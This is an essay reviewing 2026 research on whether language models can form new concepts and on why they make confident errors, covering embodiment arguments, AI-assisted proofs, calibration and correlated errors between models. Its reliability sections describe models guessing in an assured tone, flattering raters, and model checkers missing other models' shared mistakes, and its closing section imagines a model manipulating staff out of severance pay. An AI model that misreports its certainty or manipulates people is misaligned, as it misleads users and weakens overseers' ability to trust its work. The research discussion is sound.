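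Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that language models cannot reliably produce valid scientific data beyond a "novelty horizon". A task lies beyond this horizon if it meets any of three conditions.

1. It requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, which is roughly the region enclosed by an elastic sheet stretched around all the examples.
2. It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the data do not contain.
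3. It depends on information from after the training data ends.

The researchers tested the idea with a short circuit protected by diodes. A model of the GPT-5.2 generation wrote a program to simulate the measurements, first from the basic voltages and currents and then from a full description of the procedure. The researchers compared the program's output with real measurements.

The first simulation used Ohm's law to calculate one quantity from the others, so its numbers fit the law almost perfectly. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise, so their readings never fit that well. The second simulation kept the voltage below 0.3 volts, while the real circuit settled at roughly 0.7 to 1.0 volts.

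These failures are weak evidence for a horizon. Kimuya and colleagues tested one model on one circuit, and did not ask an engineer to invent the same measurements from the same description. The voltage error also seems to have little to do with novelty. An ordinary silicon diode needs about 0.7 volts to conduct well, a fact found in any electronics textbook, so the model probably failed to use something in its training data.

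A larger problem with the definition is that its first condition rules out success only if models can only interpolate, which Kimuya and colleagues assume and Gray's experiment contradicts. The condition is also far too easy to meet, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any new point falls outside the convex hull of even a very large set of examples. Taken literally, it would rule out most of what models already do well. The second condition does not always apply, even to a model trained only on text, because people write down the results of experiments.

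The third condition is the most convincing, but it applies to people as well. Nobody can know how a particular sensor behaved on a particular afternoon without measuring it or hearing from someone who did. A model could recover Gray's hidden rule from its effects on the data, but the noise in a future measurement has no effects there to learn from.

Kimuya and colleagues do not claim that models can never produce new data, and they suggest connecting a language model to a program that solves circuit equations. That would probably correct the voltage, but the noise would still have to come from a model of the sensor, which someone has to build by measuring a real sensor.

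## Whether a model without a body can form new concepts

Measuring a real sensor would give a model a fact that its records lacked, but no instrument can supply a new concept in that way. Arguments about whether AI can make discoveries often confuse new concepts with other achievements, which the history of algebra helps to separate. In the 1500s, Italian mathematicians solved a stated problem when they found formulas for the solutions of cubic and quartic equations. By 1824, Niels Henrik Abel had made the unexpected finding that no such formula works for every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then introduced a new concept by attaching to each equation a group, roughly the ways of shuffling its solutions that respect the relations between them. The structure of the group determines whether a formula exists. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding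 the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026), no list of examples could have settled the question that Galois's concept settled. Mathematicians have asked questions about groups ever since, many of them unrelated to equations.

By late 2026, AI systems had solved many problems that people had already posed, and had found approaches and mathematical objects that surprised experts. It is much less clear whether any of them has formed a new concept, as Galois did.

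### Einstein's falling observer

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the best-known argument that language models cannot form new concepts. The argument relies on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days when the street was wet. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as a wet street on a dry morning, and proposes an explanation, such as a burst pipe. Sometimes the explanation is an entirely new rule.

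Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the physical assumptions that Einstein had by 1915, but he asks where those assumptions came from.

Induction could not have produced these assumptions, he argues, because Newton's theory left almost no error to correct. Experiments had shown that an object's inertial mass (its resistance to being pushed) equals its gravitational mass (which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it) to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing the gap between prediction and observation would not have been led to revise its concepts of space and time. Deduction could not have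 produced the assumptions either, because it has to start from assumptions.

Zahavy concludes that a language model cannot make the abductive jump that led Einstein to the equivalence principle, because it has never felt its own weight. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Whatever the physicist lets go of seems to fall, and everything falls at the same rate. From inside the box, then, acceleration looks just like gravity, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy attributes it to "embodied simulation", in which Einstein imagined a situation and how it would feel to be in it.

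The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He proposes giving AI systems simulators like Genie, in which they could act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable, and see what happens.

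### Whether the jump needed a body

Even if induction and deduction were not enough, a body need not have supplied the rest. The evidence that it did is mostly Einstein's description of his own thinking, written more than a decade later. Gangloff cites a classic psychological finding that people confidently misidentify the causes of their own behavior. If Einstein's account is accurate, it still describes how only one person formed new concepts and doesn't rule out other ways.

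Bodily experience also seems to explain the less original part of the idea. Newton's law for a falling object is m_i × a = m_g × g, where m_i is the inertial mass, m_g the gravitational mass, a the acceleration and g the strength of gravity. An observer who falls alongside measures an acceleration of a′ = a − g, so

m_i × a′ = (m_g − m_i) × g

If the two masses are equal, the right side is zero and gravity disappears from the equation. A student in 1907 could have done this algebra without imagining a fall. Einstein went further and assumed that the same holds for all of physics, including light. He inferred that gravity bends light, an effect nobody has ever felt.

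In Zahavy's defense, the sensation plausibly helped Einstein decide which equation to take seriously, and Zahavy does say that the feeling of gravity cut down the number of assumptions to consider. But he adds that other strong convictions have done the same, such as Kepler's belief, inspired by Neoplatonism, that the Sun belongs at the center, which was not a bodily sensation. Zahavy's remedy raises a similar doubt, because a simulator like Genie produces pictures and cannot make an AI system feel heavy. If acting in such a simulator would be enough, then a feeling of weight isn't necessary.

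Physics also contained a contradiction that could be found without new data. Maxwell's equations, which give light a constant speed, do not fit Newton's absolute time. Zahavy thinks an AI system that searched the literature for contradictions could notice this, and he counts proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's as a deduction. But he distinguishes finding a contradiction from finding the right way to remove it.

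History supports him on that. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity that fitted special relativity and made all objects fall alike. But it predicted that gravity does not bend light, and it got Mercury's drift wrong. So the contradiction did not lead to a single theory. Einstein's elevator thought experiment didn't either, since he needed eight more years and spent two of them on incorrect equations. Mercury's drift was too small to suggest a new theory, but it could help choose between theories once there were several. A program that could generate many candidates could have used it for that.

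Another reply is that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly through deduction, by treating gravity as the effect of a particle. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) attributes this reply to Yong Zheng-Xin. Feynman's derivation shows that the equations can be reached without imagining a fall, but not that anyone could have reached them that way in 1907, because he used quantum field theory, which did not exist then, and he already knew the answer.

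Balani and Panda's example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. On their account, classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and Planck changed the rules because he could not accept this. Historians generally say instead that new measurements had contradicted the formula Planck was defending, so he fitted a better one to them and then looked for a reason why it worked. The infinite energy became a famous problem only later. In either version, he didn't need to imagine any bodily experience, so the example still counts against Zahavy. But the measurements gave Planck an error signal, so the example doesn't show discovery without one, which is the case Zahavy considers hardest.

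Balani and Panda think a model can form new concepts only if its mistakes have physical consequences for it. They prove that a fixed model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on its weights, settings and input. But this still allows uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar problems, because whether a problem is unfamiliar also depends on the input. Their better evidence is another researcher's experiment, in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while its uncertainty barely changed. The experiment shows that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether its answers were right, but not that fixing this requires a model to lose energy when it makes mistakes.

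Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues more narrowly that some discoveries consist of recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a good diagram can be enough for this. For example, researchers who study gravitational waves and researchers who study the oldest light in the universe both draw certain fields as short lines without an arrowhead, because the quantity looks the same after half a turn. Farmer describes a model that saw a figure from gravitational physics, proposed that the mathematics behind it was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass, and then checked the equivalence. He presents this as one documented case and says it is not evidence of a general ability. He also argues that using the drawing conventions does not require a body, even though people with bodies invented them.

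*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested one part of a jump, which is giving up the answer that comes naturally. In its simplest puzzle, a chain leads from one item through a hidden set to another item, and the simplest way to complete the chain is to put a single item in the set. The puzzle then adds rules. The set can have at most three items, and some operation must rearrange them, leave their links to both ends unchanged and undo itself when repeated. The only solution is a set of three items in which one stays put and the other two swap places.

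On the main version of the test, three models solved 159 of 162 such puzzles, and across all the runs, fourteen models gave the excluded default only once in 13,300 answers. So these models can give up their first idea. But Shi and colleagues told them which rules the answer had to satisfy, whereas Einstein had to decide which rules of physics to keep.

### What the proofs of 2026 contained

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so a theorem cannot refute it. But he also says that every field needs the jump, and that mathematicians explore formal systems instead of the physical world. The proofs of 2026 are therefore relevant to whether models can make the jump in any field.

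The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

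The model generalized Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It replaced these numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems and projected them onto the plane. The theorem that supplies such systems dates from the 1960s. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks people missed this construction because finding it required someone to work seriously on disproving a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be useful, and know the right part of number theory. He adds that the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

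Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thought a few hints would help a lot with this one, starting with "look for a counterexample". He expected harder results soon.

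The Jacobian conjecture is that if a map turns one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas and can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. In July, work by Anthropic's Claude Fable led to a counterexample, a map on three numbers. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so no one can tell from the result alone which of them it started from.

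In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao explains that a brute-force search was unlikely to find this map because about 1,300 coefficients all have to cancel, and a polynomial of this kind has far fewer that one can adjust. The map was a surprising new object, but the explanation that followed uses familiar concepts. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. One can't tell from the product alone which way someone chose, but a small change to the factors never causes confusion between the three. This gives a map that is reversible near every point but not overall. A further step turns it into a map on three ordinary numbers, though Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that step works.

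In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, because mathematicians already knew that local smoothing would imply both. Since the models did not discover this connection, the fact that they settled three famous problems at once is little evidence of whether the proof itself contains a new idea.

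The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. It is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly prime numbers are spread. In March, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

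In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which settles a simpler version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument builds a polynomial with a multiple zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so this limits the number of solutions. But finding multiple zeros involves derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge chose the approach using ideas from a simpler setting, and those ideas led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

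This route is new, and it could turn out to contain a new concept if mathematicians find that such chains can stand in for derivatives in other problems. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the proof seems to use "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, which mostly combined things people had already tried. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is theory-building. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge himself is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

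Mathematicians have found more new ideas in some AI proofs than in others. Scientific American reported that the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about covering a network with loops, needed surprisingly few new ideas. But Maynard says in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that an earlier result by Claude, about the function that Riemann studied, seems to provide "a new real idea".

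Gangloff wrote in August that nearly all of AI's headline results were single examples or constructions, and that models were weak at creating new kinds of object. The first claim fits the unit distance and Jacobian results, but it was out of date by November because local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis are general statements. The second claim may still be right, since proving a general statement does not require a new kind of object, and people had stated all four conjectures long before the AI results.

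### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero is better evidence that a system without a body can form concepts that people lack, because it learned chess without any human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts inside its network. They compared the network's internal activity along the continuation that AlphaZero's search selected with its activity along worse continuations the search had also examined. They treated a direction in that activity as a candidate concept if it reliably separated the two.

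Schut's team kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable and unfamiliar. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker network agreed with AlphaZero more often in new positions after training on positions that illustrated the concept. It counted as unfamiliar if it was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, but with so few participants and no control group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. The first part of the study, which didn't depend on the grandmasters, found patterns that guided AlphaZero's play and were hard to recover from human games.

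These count as concepts in the sense that they let a system sort positions and draw conclusions about them. They are more modest than Galois's groups because the rules and aim of chess stayed the same. AlphaZero also learned by acting, though only on a chessboard, so the result is better evidence about learning without a body than about learning from records.

### Old texts and unpublished results

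A direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained on historical text up to a cutoff, but by 1913 Einstein had already published the equivalence principle. A model with that cutoff could be used to test whether AI can get from the principle to the equations of 1915, which Zahavy thinks plausible. Testing the jump to the principle itself would require a model trained only on text from before late 1907.

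The test would also have to rule out leaks, since a modern preface to an old book could contain the answer. The researchers behind the 1913 model asked questions about 2,344 historical events, because a model that knows about events after its cutoff has seen later text. They also measured how well the models predicted descriptions of events, and found that prediction got worse around the cutoff, as it should if most later text was absent. A leaked theory could be harder to detect than a leaked event, because the wording of a question may already contain the new concept.

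*Nothing from Something* (2026) avoids this problem by studying a much smaller discovery. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that required it. The models had difficulty with these problems, but training on ordinary language beforehand helped. Ordinary language includes many words like "nothing" and "none", so the models may have learned part of the concept from people who already had it. The result therefore doesn't show that language helps a model invent concepts.

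A theoretical argument that all such tests must fail applies to arbitrary facts, but much less to theories that earlier knowledge makes probable. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. It proves that the expected share of discoveries in a model's output cannot exceed the probability, given the data, of the most likely unseen statement. If the unseen statements are strangers' birthdays, that probability is about 1 in 365, and no learner can do better. Discovery becomes practically impossible under the proof's assumptions that true statements are extremely rare and that no unseen statement stands out as likely. But 2,741 + 8,306 = 11,047 may be absent from the data and still be nearly certain to anyone who has learned to add.

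In physics, the published successes look more like the unit distance result than like general relativity. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact, and they had a standard argument that some amplitudes are zero for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons* shows that this argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, and gives formulas for that case. The result corrects a calculation within existing theory, and no experiment has confirmed it.

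In biology, experiments did confirm an AI system's idea. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini, proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading idea was that they use tails taken from a range of viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this in the laboratory but not yet published it, so the system could not have read the answer. But it did have an earlier paper of theirs reporting that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to realize that different tails would let the DNA enter different bacteria.

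## What missing experience and inherited errors do to reliability

Penadés knew the co-scientist's leading idea was right because his laboratory had already done the experiment. Most people who ask a model a question have no such result to check the answer against. How far they should trust the answer depends partly on why models make mistakes.

Some failures come from how a model receives text, not from human mistakes or the lack of a body. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

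### Falsehoods that people repeat

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions to which some people believe a false answer, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same type. Inherited errors would produce this pattern, because a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including the false claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis.

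Later stages of training removed many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which such training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In one, by Thomas Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of its claims and rated 127 as true.

TruthfulQA is now a weak test of the best models because its questions and answers have been online for five years. It also could never measure errors that everyone shares, since its writers had to know the right answers. Raters can't detect such errors either. The improvement therefore shows that models no longer make many of the errors that well-informed people had already rejected.

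### Know-how and facts that the records lack

Other failures occur because nobody wrote down the necessary know-how. Software manuals explain which button to click, but not how to get the pointer onto it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the tasks models could do by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software and reasoning tasks they could do. It adds that the makers of one such test traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation, because models did about as badly on another test that gave them the underlying structure of each web page.

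A model can learn to click by practicing, which is easy to do on a computer. It is harder for a model to learn through practice what the staff of a particular workplace know. METR measures its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Some of that expertise is in textbooks, but some is specific to the workplace, such as knowing which part of the code breaks when someone changes it.

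This may help explain a difference reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run its finished models. Writing that code may also just be harder.

Models also lack facts that appear in very few records. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

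A method that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate how common such errors should be. If 20% of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

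Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from experience, so having a body would not help a model do it. A body also would not supply the context missing from a speaker's words, or reveal the state of a fuse box in a house the model can't see. A person who lacks such facts can ask, look them up or admit to not knowing. A model can often do the same, but it is unreliable when itguesses instead, in the same tone it uses for facts it has learned.

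### When several models make the same mistake

Asking a second model can catch such guesses, but this works poorly if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

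Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size or design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Overlapping training data is a likely cause of models choosing the same wrong answer, but Kim and colleagues did not test it directly. Picking at random is also a low standard of comparison. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so two students who both got a question wrong would probably also choose the same option more than a third of the time.

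The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong according to the key. All 37 gave the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. Some of those answers may well be correct. Faulty keys could explain part of the link with accuracy, because when two models make fewer real mistakes, bad keys account for a larger share of their supposed errors.

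Shared errors can make one model much worse at catching another's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a second, equally accurate model answers the same questions and objects whenever it disagrees. If their errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on 40 of those 200 questions and would miss about 13 errors, where it chose the same wrong option. But questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If the second model is wrong on 100 of the 200 and chooses the same wrong option on 60% of those, it misses 60 errors.

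*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts two models' identical wrong answers as a share of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This measure depends on both how often the models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same company as the grading model, because the key marked their shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models scored too low because they lost points for correct answers where the grading model was wrong. A developer who uses an older model to grade a newer one could therefore underestimate the improvement.

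A checker that reads the reasoning behind an answer may do better than these figures suggest, because it can find a mistake in an argument without knowing the right conclusion. Running a program's tests is more reliable still, because the result does not depend on what another model would have answered.

The overlap also affects people whom models assess. In a simulation with real résumés, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference is reasonable agreement about who was unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is also more likely to be wrongly rejected at the next firm.

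### The internal embodiment proposal

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio, Iacoboni and Narayanan want to build a check on confident error into the model itself. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. Most work on giving AI a body concerns external embodiment, such as controlling a robot arm, but Kadambi and colleagues argue that a system also needs internal embodiment.

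One view is that information from inside the body differs in kind from information about the outside world. The weather can vary widely without killing anyone, but a person's body temperature has to stay within a few degrees, so the brain must predict and control it closely. A dangerous change in body temperature alters what the person pays attention to and does next.

Language models have nothing at stake in this way. Iacoboni told UCLA Health that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". McNulty (2026) reports a similar point from Kadambi in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, along with the hope that internal embodiment would lead a system to delay answering or look for more information instead of guessing.

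The preprint proposes signals for energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect what the system finds rewarding. UCLA Health lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and says the signals need not copy human biology. Only the second list has much to do with confident error, because a low battery is a good reason for a robot to recharge but doesn't show whether a date is right.

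The researchers also propose new tests. In one kind, a system's simulated energy and temperature would fluctuate, and it would sometimes have to rest or look for food even though this interfered with its assigned task. Another would measure whether systems help one another. A third would test self-monitoring. Kadambi and colleagues point out that a model can criticize its own earlier answer without any access to its internal state, because the answer is in the text, so a good test of self-monitoring would have to rule this out.

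All of this is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment on a language model with internal embodiment. The closest evidence it cites on self-monitoring comes from small networks that classified more efficiently when they also had to predict their own internal activity. Those studies did not test whether the networks made fewer confident mistakes.

### Other explanations for confident error

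Research on calibration allows an indirect test. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. If only 750 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A model can be perfectly calibrated with no information about the answers, for example by giving each option in four-option questions a 25% probability.

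GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it had been trained only to predict text. In OpenAI's 2023 results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points at that stage and about 7.4 points after reinforcement learning. If confident error came from having no internal consequences for being wrong, models trained only to predict text should be badly calibrated too. GPT-4 had no body before or after reinforcement learning, so something about the later training must have caused the change.

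Training on prediction already penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a statement is true 70% of the time, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gives the statement a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39. The average penalty is lowest when the model's confidence matches the true frequency.

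A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, but when it writes a sentence it has to pick one. It could write "I don't know", but people who write about someone's birthday nearly always give a date, and the model imitates their text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model matching its training text this closely must make errors on arbitrary facts like birthdays.

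Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but it often rewards confident answers instead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Overconfidence is therefore partly an inherited error, because the model learns it from a weakness in human judgment.

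Tests of language models add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Students also bluff on exams scored this way, so missing bodily experience is not needed to explain the guessing.

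Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model the price of a mistake. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, where a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should decline. One that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

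They also point out that a program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a confident falsehood. Such a program has no internal costs and no body. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs, but the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, so even "I don't know" would presumably count.

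So a system can avoid confident error without internal penalties, and external penalties explain the known results better. On both explanations, a system will be careful only if it is penalized for carelessness. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where inventing an answer, such as someone's birthday, soon leads to embarrassment. This is closer to an argument for social participation than for a body.

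Models may already have some of the signals that Kadambi and colleagues want. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can judge their own answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is right. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. These findings could all be true if models have information about their uncertainty that training doesn't teach them to express. The findings date from 2025 or earlier, so they may not describe the best models of late 2026.

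A lasting internal signal might be most useful in long tasks. An agent that has made forty small guesses in ten hours of work may be confident about each one and still be unlikely to have got them all right. A signal that built up with every guess could prompt it to stop and ask. Researchers could test this by training one model with such a signal and another with the same penalties for mistakes but no signal, then comparing them on unfamiliar subjects.

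### The body or the feedback

Models without bodies have become most capable in software. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. In 2025 METR put the horizon on its mostly software tasks at about 100 minutes, doubling about every four months. By early 2026, according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

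Software tasks need no body and give quick feedback, so results on them can't show which of the two matters. Tasks that need no body but have no quick check are more informative. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A body would presumably not have helped with either task.

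Similarly, in OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but agents still complete only short tasks reliably. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with four hours on METR's tasks.

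Part of this difference comes from how people estimated the hours, since OpenAI's staff know their own systems and METR's testers had to work things out. Naam also had to adjust for researchers giving the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. But Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A computer could score all the tasks, none involved other agents, and very few carried a severe penalty for mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy.

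Having a body does not make long tasks possible either. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) trained robots to do tasks such as hanging a towel, in which one arm fetches the hanger while two others fold and lift the towel. The robots succeeded in 129 of 150 trials over six tasks. Successful trials took an average of 84 seconds for hanging the towel, and about 50 and 58 seconds for two of the other tasks. These are the robots' times, so they are not comparable with METR's, but tasks that take about a minute are still much shorter than a day of programming.

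Self-driving cars have sensors, act in the physical world and have enormous amounts of data, but METR estimated in 2025 that Tesla's system was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with two to six a year for software and reasoning. Cars can't safely practice crashing, and because serious driving mistakes are rare, it takes many miles to find out whether a change has helped.

Physical tasks with quick feedback are the remaining combination. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a racing drone won most of its races against three champion human pilots. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. Flying through gates is a narrow physical skill, and the drone learned it because a computer could detect at once whether it had passed a gate or crashed.

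Access to feedback therefore explains these differences better than having a body does, although the two are hard to separate for physical tasks. A simulator can give a drone feedback when it misses a gate because people can describe the physics of flight well enough. Nobody has described how to turn a patient over in bed without hurting them that well, so a robot would have to learn much of it by touching people, slowly and under supervision.

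There seem to be no comparable measurements for social tasks. METR noted in 2025 that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States were management and nursing, and that its benchmarks hardly covered the skills either one needs. Measuring how models perform in both would help separate the effect of lacking a body from other explanations. A manager's work takes little physical skill, but a year can pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right, and even then people may disagree. If models are nearly as far behind in management as in the physical side of nursing, giving them bodies would not close most of the gap.

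## What follows for alignment

Alignment means making a system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. This takes more than competence. A model might predict how staff will react to a layoff as well as any manager, and then use that skill to talk them out of their severance pay. Alignment also depends on concepts, because people state much of what they value in words like "harm" and "consent", and a system can only follow those words as it understands them.

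### Starting with human concepts

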